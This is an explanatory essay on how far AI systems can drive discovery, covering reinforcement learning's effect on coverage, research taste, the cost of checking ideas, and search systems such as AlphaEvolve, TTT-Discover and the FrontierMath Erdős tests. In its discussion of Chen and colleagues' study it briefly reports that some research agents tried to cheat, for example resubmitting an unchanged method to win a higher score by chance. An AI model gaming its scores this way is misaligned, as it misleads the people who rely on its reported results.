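The usual way to train on outcomes is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a verifier marks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This could teach the model new methods, or it could just make the model repeat methods it already had and lose some of the rarer ones.

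Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They measured the share of problems each model solved at least once in a given number of attempts. The trained models were ahead with a single attempt, but the base models, which had not had this training, caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

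A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest questions that each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers also found that the base model could already produce the kinds of reasoning that the trained model used. They concluded that current training makes a model more likely to produce good solutions but doesn't extend the range of problems it can solve.

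Training can make a model more reliable at solving some problems while reducing the total number it can solve. Suppose a base model can solve 60 of 100 problems, each with a 2% chance per attempt. After training, it can solve only 50, but with a 30% chance per attempt. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves about 1 problem and the trained model about 15. With ten attempts per problem, they solve about 11 and 49. The base model solves more than the trained model only after about 90 attempts per problem.

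Which model is better for discovery therefore depends on how many attempts can be checked. The base model's wider coverage may be worth having if a computer can quickly check thousands of proofs or programs, but the trained model is much more useful if each attempt needs a week in a laboratory. Yue and colleagues point out that even random text would contain a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. Comparing the models is useful only at a number of attempts that someone could realistically make and check.

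One proposed mechanism for the narrowing is "entropy collapse", which *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next words. In entropy collapse, training converges too quickly, and the model becomes overconfident and stops trying alternatives.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the hardest problems may teach the model nothing. In a common form of this training, each attempt gets a score of

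*A* = (*r* − *r̄*) / (*σ* + *ε*),

where *r* is its reward, *r̄* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all the attempts at that problem, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets a positive score and the others get negative ones. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every score is zero, so the reward gives the model nothing to learn from.

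One study tested adding a teacher's worked solutions to reinforcement learning, using five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the ones it could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. They then trained it on a few of the teacher's solutions, for 20 problems near the limit of its ability, before returning to reinforcement learning. They ran this cycle three times. Compared with the base models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average coverage at 256 attempts (the share of problems solved at least once) by 0.5 percentage points, while the version with a teacher raised it by 9.8 points.

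The result shows that training can extend coverage, but it doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, who also found that a model can learn new kinds of reasoning from a stronger teacher. When nobody knows the solution to a problem, there may be no teacher to learn it from. Cai and colleagues' remedy is therefore better evidence that a model can catch up with existing knowledge than that it can go beyond it.

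ProRL is a more direct challenge because it continues reinforcement learning for longer. Cai and colleagues cite evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve. This is compatible with their argument about failed attempts, since a model that learns nothing from a problem today may be able to solve it after improving on easier ones. If the chance of success per attempt is 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success, but if practice on other problems raises that chance to 5%, 56% of groups do.

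The dispute is therefore about whether useful intermediate problems exist and whether training preserves enough variety to benefit from them. The evidence for narrowing is good for the models and training runs that Yue and colleagues studied, and the 2026 results for ordinary reinforcement learning agree with it. But these results come from limited training runs, mostly of small models on problems with known answers, so they don't establish a limit for larger systems that train for longer or learn from long sequences of experiments.

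### From games to research

Games make exploration easy to measure because the researchers know where the best solution is. They also leave out much of the background knowledge a scientist would use. A chemist looking for a catalyst knows a great deal about related substances, while a model in HillSearch is given only the information that the curve may have several peaks. A research system can also run software, and the heuristics in *Failing to Explore* take a few lines of code, so a model with programming tools could write and run one instead of choosing every query itself.

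An AI system might not think to hold back part of a limited budget until it has evidence that a type of problem will recur. *AllocBench* (2026) tested whether models do this. When the choice was presented as an abstract task, Claude Opus 4.8 committed the budget on first seeing a type of problem only 4% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 24%. When the same information was presented as a decision about tools, the rates were 99% and 100%. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, showed the same change.

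Here the models did better at the abstract game than at the more practical task, so games don't always exaggerate the deficit. The result also shows that some strong models of 2026 still committed early, even though they could avoid it in another setting. But it concerns budgeting, which is only one part of exploration, so it doesn't show that these models would still lose to the heuristics in *Failing to Explore*. JafariRaviz and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and tested longer reasoning only on smaller models, so their results are weak evidence about large models that reason at length.

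Two other studies from 2026 come closer to open-ended research, where nobody provides a score to maximise. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) put models in three text-based worlds for up to 100 steps and told them only to gather useful information. A separate, fixed model then attempted tasks in those worlds, so any difference in its success came from the quality of the exploration. The open-source models explored little on their own. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared the goals people set themselves with those chosen by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models. The models chose different goals from people, though not necessarily worse ones.

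Using several companies' models widens a laboratory's search only if the models have different ideas. If three models each have an independent 20% chance of finding a given idea, the chance that at least one finds it is 49%. If they all find and miss the same ideas, the chance stays at 20%. Experiments give some reason to expect overlap. Models from several developers did worse than the same heuristics in *Failing to Explore*, and models from both Anthropic and OpenAI committed too early in *AllocBench*. But models with the same weakness can still propose different ideas, so this is only indirect evidence about how similar their research ideas would be.

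The software around a model also affects how it searches. AlphaEvolve, for example, doesn't depend on one model deciding in a single conversation when to abandon an approach. Cunningham quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 on a task of making low-level code run faster. The best speed-up was 190-fold with Anthropic's standard supporting software and 427-fold with an experimental version. Wider exploration might explain the difference, but the two versions may have differed in other ways.

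## Choosing which ideas to test and judging the results

However widely a system explores, someone has to choose which of its ideas to test and then judge the results. AI systems do this well in some kinds of research and badly in others, and much of the difference seems to depend on how easily and reliably people can check a result.

### Why a fast reasoner still has to experiment

How much a researcher learns depends on how many experiments they run, how much general insight they draw from each one, and how informative the chosen experiments are. These factors roughly multiply, so a laboratory that picks experiments twice as informative learns about as much as one that runs twice as many.

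Choosing informative experiments takes reasoning, since a careful planner can work out what an experiment might reveal before running it. It also takes research taste, which people mostly acquire by doing research in a field. People have no instinct for which experiments will reveal how a new material behaves, whereas children and young animals evolved an instinct for play, which teaches them to control their bodies and get along with others. A newcomer to a field therefore starts with little taste for it, and even an expert's taste goes out of date as the field changes.

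A reasoner that was far faster than any person and knew everything people have written down would still lack any fact that nobody has recorded and that doesn't follow from the recorded ones. It would have to run experiments to learn such facts, though faster reasoning would help it choose better experiments and learn more from them.

This argument is sound for empirical fields and rules out doing chemistry by pure thought, but it doesn't establish how many experiments a fast reasoner would need. It might need slightly fewer than people do or a thousand times fewer. A few tests may be enough if a field has strong hidden structure. An accurate simulation can replace many physical tests, and a mathematical proof needs no outside observations.

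It's also unclear how far taste is specific to a field. Some habits of good researchers probably transfer, such as open-mindedness and planning for surprises. Experts who change fields usually contribute only after they know the new one well, which suggests that the rest of their taste doesn't transfer. But the delay may instead come from having to learn the new field's facts, many of which language models already know. A better test would be to give insiders and outsiders the same background reading and ask them to predict the results of unpublished experiments. If the outsiders did as well, that would suggest taste is mostly general.

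AI systems might also acquire taste in ways that people can't. Copies of a model can share everything they observe, and developers could train models on laboratory notes and interviews with experts. It's less clear that current models learn much from their own experience. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI. Leading models played a complex board game and kept notes on the lessons they learned, but their play was no better after 30 trials.

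### Testing the most promising candidates first

Suppose a chemist has 1,000 candidate molecules, of which 10 work. If she tests them in random order, the 10 good molecules divide the 990 bad ones into 11 groups of equal average size, so she can expect 90 failures before her first success, or 91 tests in all. If a predictive model places all 10 good molecules in its top 100 and she tests those first, in random order, she can expect about 8 failures before her first success, or about 9 tests in all.

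Although this model is wrong about 90 of its top 100 candidates, it saves nine tenths of the work. Even if only five of the good molecules were in the top 100, she would need 17 tests on average.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, call this prioritised search. (Cunningham's draft credits what seems to be the same model to Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb.) The innovator ranks the candidates by their predicted chance of success, *q*. A success is worth 1 and each test costs *c*. The best strategy is to test the candidates from the top of the list and stop when one succeeds or when the next candidate's *q* is lower than *c*.

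The chance of reaching candidate *z* without a success is

*S* = (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*₍z−1₎).

Adding up these chances for every candidate worth testing gives the average number of tests, and adding up *S*(*q* − *c*) for the same candidates gives the average profit. The table compares two rankings of the same five candidates when a test costs 0.08.

| | Ranking by intuition | Ranking by AI |
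|---|---|---|
| Chances of success, best first | 20%, 15%, 10%, 5%, 2% | 40%, 9%, 1%, 1%, 1% |
| Candidates worth testing | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of finding a success | 39% | 45% |
| Average number of tests | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Average profit | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The chances in each ranking add up to 52%, so the AI model's estimates are no higher overall than the chemist's. Its ranking is better only because it more accurately identifies which ideas will succeed.

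In this example, better predictions reduce the number of candidates worth testing. They can also increase it by revealing good prospects among candidates that used to look hopeless. Agrawal and colleagues regard prediction and testing as complements because better predictions make investment in testing more profitable. They warn that the gains from AI may not appear without that investment.

Slow tests make ranking less useful. If each test takes years, as with new drugs, the innovator may have to start several at once instead of stopping at the first success. With the ranking by intuition, only two candidates would then be worth testing, and the average profit would fall from 0.19 to 0.16, before counting any cost of delay.

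The candidate most likely to succeed isn't always the best one to test first. Suppose one candidate has a 10% chance of being worth 10, another has a 50% chance of being worth 2, each test costs 0.5, and the innovator can use only one candidate in the end. Both are worth 1 on average before costs. Testing the less likely candidate first gives an average profit of 0.95, against 0.90 for the reverse order, because its success would make the second test unnecessary. An innovator may also test an unlikely candidate because the result would improve later predictions.

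The AI Futures Project built the AI Futures Model to forecast the automation of AI research. In the model, coding labour and experimental compute determine how many experiments an AI company can run, and research taste determines the average value of each experiment. Doubling that value has the same effect as doubling the number of experiments.

The predictive model cuts the number of tests the chemist needs by a factor of about ten. Even with a perfect ranking she would have to run one test, so better taste could not cut the number by a factor of more than 91. The possible reduction is larger when good candidates are rarer. With 10 good molecules in a million, random testing would take about 91,000 tests, and good taste could eliminate nearly all of them.

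Ranking candidates is only one part of research. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into finding a question, having an idea about it, generating specific designs and testing them. They expect AI to help most with generating designs, for which there is often plenty of data from earlier designs. They expect people to remain necessary for tasks that depend on judgement and have little data, including much of the work on questions and ideas.

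In their model, a team's overall productivity is the product of its productivity at the four stages. This fits poorly with their emphasis on bottlenecks, because doubling productivity at any stage doubles the total, however slow the other stages are. They also assume, rather than show, that human judgement will continue to be needed.

In one case, AI helped to find a question. Ludwig and Mullainathan used an algorithm to alter mug shots so that a judge would be more likely to release the person before trial. People then compared the original and altered photographs and named two differences: how well-groomed and how full-faced the defendants looked. The algorithm found a pattern that researchers would probably have missed, but people had to put it into words as a hypothesis.

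### How good AI systems' judgement is

Research ideas can seem better before they are tested than after. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, experts in language processing rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from other experts. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea from one of the two sources. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and the AI ideas no longer scored higher.

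This result reflects badly on the expert raters as well as the model, since they failed to see from a proposal what 100 hours of work revealed. But the ideas came from a 2024 model, so the study is weak evidence about the taste of current systems.

Kirgis and colleagues ran a more recent test, in which AI agents (models that can run programs and use tools over many steps) did the whole project. The team took the central questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of predictive model no longer resemble the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded Claude's papers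 as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They objected to the choice of data and experiments, and to conclusions that the evidence didn't support.

Both sets of authors found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents struggled to decide what to do with those ideas. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours on the basis of small experiments, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. This resembles the early commitment that JafariRaviz and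 colleagues found in puzzles, so the same weakness can also appear in realistic research.

The agents could send drafts to other AI systems for review, and their own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. These reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later identified, but mixed them with many minor ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and never started again with a different approach.

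Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use AI reviewers to train AI systems to do better research. But both papers being reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The AI reviewers were also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers the experts considered clear failures.

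A shortage of resources doesn't explain the result very well, since both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Repeating the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, although this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

There are still good reasons for caution, since the study covers only two papers and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question, which they had worked on for months. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that their doubts could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study.

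In both projects, the agents proposed sensible ideas on a specialised topic but made the same general mistakes, such as giving up too early and giving serious and minor criticisms equal weight. This is limited evidence that field-specific taste was not the main thing they lacked. Both topics belong to machine learning, though, and agents might do worse in fields with less published research.

AI agents did much better when they had a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to find training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear, in small language models. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again.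 The score measured how far the method had moved the model from its untrained behaviour towards perfect behaviour, as a share of the total gap.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs some of the researchers, reports that Claude closed 82% of the gap on deception in one run, while methods from six human researchers closed 20% on average.

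Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them, while the agents made about 150 scored attempts per problem. Picking the highest of 150 scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. If all the methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high. An error of that size couldn't explain the gap on deception, but the chance to make 150 attempts might.

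The experiment therefore compared a long search with single guesses, so it can't show whether Claude or the researchers had better taste. A fairer test would compare the agents' first proposals with the researchers', or let the researchers revise their ideas after seeing the scores.

Other results suggest that taste mattered little in this setting. In 30 additional runs, giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. The range of ideas that agents tried also didn't correlate with how well they did. With a reliable score every half hour, an agent can quickly abandon a bad starting point, so choosing a good one matters less.

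Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the underlying model can't explain why Chen's agents succeeded and Kirgis's failed. The most obvious difference is that Chen's agents could find out quickly whether an idea had worked, while Kirgis's had to judge for themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, fits this pattern. Its agents could also score their attempts, and they outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. But Chen's problems were also narrower than Kirgis's, and the software around the agents was different, so scoring may not fully explain the difference in results.

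### The cost of checking

AI systems have an advantage when ideas are easy to check, because they can produce many ideas with little effort, even if most are bad. If an idea takes *g* units of effort to produce and *v* to check, and succeeds with probability *p*, each success takes an average of (*g* + *v*)/*p* units.

Suppose an AI system's ideas cost $1 each and 1% of them work, while an expert's ideas cost $1,000 each and 10% work. If checking an idea on a computer costs one cent, each success costs about $100 from the AI system and $10,000 from the expert. If checking an idea takes a $1,000 experiment, each success costs about $100,000 from the AI system and $20,000 from the expert. The higher cost of checking is enough to change the AI system from a hundred times cheaper than the expert to five times as expensive.

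A check that takes little compute also has to measure the right thing. Chen and colleagues found that methods didn't generalise when agents tried to improve their score on a single benchmark, so they used three to five benchmarks for each problem. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method doesn't improve the score on one or more of them. They also tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents never saw. Some agents still tried to cheat, and the researchers excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including some in which an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

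Expert opinion, the usual substitute for a score, is slow and inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed days of work by specialists. They also describe experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the process.

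Unreliable checking becomes a bigger problem as AI makes papers easier to produce. Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI-written papers contain an important and correct result, and reviewers accept 90% of the good papers and 10% of the bad ones. They will accept 9 good papers and 99 bad ones, so eleven out of twelve accepted papers will be bad. This problem does not arise in the main model of prioritised search, where, by assumption, a test never passes a bad candidate.

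Cunningham argues that expensive checks are less of an obstacle if AI can also predict which ideas are worth checking. He adds that computers can make some tests cheaper, for example by simulating whether a building will stand up. Extending the earlier example shows how much prediction can save. Suppose the AI system generates 1,000 ideas at $1 each, 10 of them work, and a model ranks all 10 in its top 100.

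| Source of ideas | Cost per success, with $0.01 checks | Cost per success, with $1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI system, every idea tested | $101 | $100,100 |
| AI system, top 100 tested | $100 | $10,100 |
| Human expert | $10,000 | $20,000 |

Ranking the ideas saves almost nothing when each check costs a cent, but at $1,000 per check it saves about 90% and makes the AI system cheaper than the expert again.

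Cunningham presents his argument as a disagreement with Demis Hassabis, but their views may be closer than he implies. According to Agrawal and colleagues in *AI in Science*, Hassabis considers a scientific problem suitable for AI if it has a huge number of possible combinations, a clear objective, and enough real or simulated data to train a model. A problem can meet these conditions even when each new test is expensive, if earlier research or a good simulation has already supplied the data.

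## What more inference compute buys

When a computer can check every result, the simplest way to use more inference compute is to run the same model on the same problem repeatedly. The benefit depends on the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

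1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% in a hundred attempts and 63% in a thousand. More compute helps in this case because it allows more attempts, but no number of attempts will help if *p* is zero.

Coverage is the average of this chance over a set of problems. If half the problems have a *p* of 0.001 and the other half have a *p* of zero, coverage is about 5% after 100 attempts and 32% after 1,000. With more attempts it approaches 50% but never exceeds it, because the system cannot solve the other half of the problems.

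Real sets of problems are more mixed. For example, a set of 100 might contain 20 problems with a 10% chance of being solved per attempt, 20 with a 1% chance, 20 with a 0.1% chance and 40 with no chance.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 60 |
| 100,000 | 60 |

Between 10 and 1,000 attempts, each tenfold increase leads to another 18 to 20 solved problems. This steady progress ends soon after 1,000 attempts, but a researcher who stopped there would see no sign of that.

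*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reported early evidence of this steady progress. The share of problems solved by at least one attempt often rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, and kept rising as that number grew ten-thousandfold. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, an open model fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. If every issue had had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed, ten attempts would have fixed 82% of them. The chances must therefore have varied widely, with many close to zero.

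Failures alone can't prove that *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is exactly zero. After 1,000 failures, a researcher can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 0.3%. The value of *p* also depends on the model, its training, its tools, the instructions and how much compute each attempt may use, as well as the problem.

### Building on the best attempts

Independent attempts don't build on partial successes. Suppose an improvement requires 15 changes to a program, and a model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all 15 right in one attempt is one in a quadrillion. But if a verifier can recognise each correct change and the system keeps it, all 15 take about 150 attempts, or 10 per change.

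AlphaEvolve, the Google system that repeatedly edits an algorithm, exploits this. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, the user provides a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version of it. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a program to improve from a database, along with some other earlier programs for inspiration.
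2. It puts them in a prompt with their scores and any background information from the user.
3. A language model proposes edits.
4. Evaluators run the edited program, usually on easy tests first so that bad programs fail early.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, because editing only the current best program could trap the search at a local optimum. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, generated most of the proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro generated occasional better ones.

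AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals per problem, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. Google can therefore use around 100 hours of computing time to evaluate a single proposal.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of this kind, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve reached the new matrix algorithms through 15 successive rounds of edits. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics where the goal was to construct an object with a better score. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Its scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and a program it improved cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

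The team removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. In one version, the model got the same starting program every time, so it couldn't build on earlier attempts. With the same compute, this version did worse on both test problems, matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central one. A version that used only a small model also did worse on matrix multiplication. Within the compute budgets tested, more attempts didn't make up for using a weaker model or failing to reuse good results.

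The compute budget leaves out a lot of human work. External mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them. Google DeepMind claims, in a passage quoted by METR, that the system can study large classes of problems without much expert supervision for each one. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both accounts could be true if the first problem of a new type is hard to formulate and later problems of that type are easy.

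Google's proprietary system isn't essential. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Training on a single problem

AlphaEvolve's language models don't change during the search. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which also trains the model while it works on a problem. The aim is to find one excellent solution to that problem, so it doesn't matter if the model gets worse at everything else.

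The system starts with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and runs for 50 rounds. In each round, it picks eight starting points from its earlier solutions and makes 64 attempts to improve on each. It scores all 512 attempts, then adjusts the model to make attempts like the best ones more likely. A full run makes 25,600 attempts and costs around $500.

To choose a starting point, the system gives each earlier solution *s* a score of

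*Q*(*s*) + *c* · *P*(*s*) · √(1 + *T*) / (1 + *n*(*s*)).

*Q* is the best result the system has reached from that solution, and *P* is higher for solutions that rank well themselves. *T* counts all the expansions so far, *n* counts those that began from this solution or its descendants, and *c* sets how much the second term matters. A solution that isn't being expanded gradually gains on the leaders because *T* keeps growing while its *n* stays the same.

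The training rule also favours exceptional results. Suppose three attempts score 0, 2 and 3. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares each score with the average of 1.67, so it encourages both the 2 and the 3. TTT-Discover instead gives an attempt with score *R* a weight of

e^(*βR*) / (average of e^(*βR*)),

and encourages attempts with weights above 1. If *β* is 2, the three weights are about 0.01, 0.36 and 2.64, so it encourages only the 3. The system adjusts *β* during the run, and a separate penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

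In a good recent test of repeated sampling, Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared this with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model. The kernel in the table is a low-level graphics-chip program that performs an operation used in AlphaFold. The contests are past competitions on AtCoder, a programming site. The last problem is to remove measurement noise from data on gene activity in single cells.

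| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Kernel on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
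| Geometry contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Scheduling contest, millions (higher) | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 |
| Cell-data noise removal (higher) | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Independent attempts beat the best human result on two of the seven problems, and on minimum overlap they also beat AlphaEvolve. On the kernel problem, though, they produced a program nearly four times slower than the best human one. TTT-Discover beat the best human result on all seven problems with the same number of attempts.

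It did less well on two other problems. It had no statistically significant advantage over the best human entry on a second kernel task, and it only matched the best known results for packing circles into a square.

The kernel task also shows where the gain came from. The researchers measured these times with their own timer, so they differ slightly from the contest's.

| Training during the search | Starting point for each attempt | Best time, microseconds |
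|---|---|---|
| Yes | Earlier solutions, chosen with the formula above | 1,203 |
| Yes | Usually the best solution so far | 1,329 |
| No | Earlier solutions, chosen with the formula above | 2,061 |
| Yes | From scratch | 5,274 |
| No | From scratch | 5,352 |

Building on earlier solutions cut the time by 61% even without training. Training helped a great deal when the model could build on earlier solutions, but achieved almost nothing when every attempt started from scratch. This is good evidence that how a system uses its attempts can matter more than how many it makes, though this breakdown covers only one problem.

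A better search method also made up for a weaker model. In the geometry contest, ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system that used several of the leading models of 2025, improved a program from fifth place to second. TTT-Discover started from the same program and reached first place with gpt-oss-120b. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) tries to reduce the compute needed for the kind of training TTT-Discover uses. It trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes, while a much larger model writes the solutions.

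The discoveries vary a lot in size. On an A100 chip, TTT-Discover's kernel took less than half as long to run as the best human one. The competition's organisers judged its strategy similar to that of the best human entries but better executed. The minimum-overlap result lowered the best known upper bound on a constant by about 0.01%, which closed about 2.5% of the gap between the upper and lower bounds. METR finds it puzzling that such cheap gains haven't sped up public record-setting.

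### A fixed budget for open problems

Partial progress counts in an optimisation problem, but a proof is either valid or invalid. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested what AI systems can do on proof problems with a fixed budget. It used 68 unsolved conjectures from a collection of problems associated with the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs the collection, chose ones that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them.

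Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models worked without human help or internet access, and had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

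Epoch accidentally gave Astra a larger budget than intended. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each instead of $300. The extra money produced only one more solution, which cost $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score.

They made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various changes to the software around it. The table includes the attempts from the main run.

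| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

All this cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main run. The first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the next three about $67,000 each. The 14 successful attempts together cost less than $4,600, so almost all the money went on failed attempts.

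Astra's chance of success was clearly high on two conjectures and moderate on three. The evidence is much weaker for the other 56, which Astra attempted only about three times each. A conjecture with a 10% chance per attempt would go unsolved after three attempts 73% of the time. If all 56 had a 10% chance, about 17 of the 172 attempts should have succeeded, and none did, so most of the chances must be lower. They could easily be 1%, in which case 100 more attempts at each conjecture would settle about 35 of the 56, for roughly $3 million at $550 per attempt. If the chances are zero, those attempts would settle none.

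A higher spending limit per attempt can also help, because some proofs cost more to find than the limit allows. Four of the successful attempts cost more than $300, so even a thousand attempts capped at $300 each might not have found those proofs.

Model quality mattered more than budget on conjectures 74 and 126. Astra once settled conjecture 74 for $47, while the four older models failed with up to $300. If each older model had a 50% chance on each of the two conjectures, all eight attempts would fail only 0.4% of the time, but with a 10% chance, all eight would fail 43% of the time. The older models were therefore almost certainly worse, but they might still have succeeded with more attempts.

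Other cases suggest that older models can sometimes reach a result that a newer one found first. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable later proved one of Astra's results in ordinary chat sessions. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that after GPT-5.4 Pro solved an open problem, three other models could solve it at least some of the time. In both cases, someone had already picked out a problem that AI could solve, which can greatly reduce the compute needed.

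Astra's failures in Epoch's tests didn't mark a lasting limit, since at least 12 conjectures beyond the five it solved have now been solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by October 29, 2026, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The count doesn't show whether better models or more attempts led to the additional solutions.

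The scores may also understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a valid argument and fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI proof of another Erdős conjecture that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model may therefore use some of its inference budget to write a proof in Lean rather than to find it.

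### When there is no verifier

High coverage is of little use if nobody can tell which attempts succeeded. Without a verifier, one option is to take the model's most common answer, but this works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. A discovery that appears once in a thousand attempts will almost certainly not be the most common answer, and more attempts won't change that.

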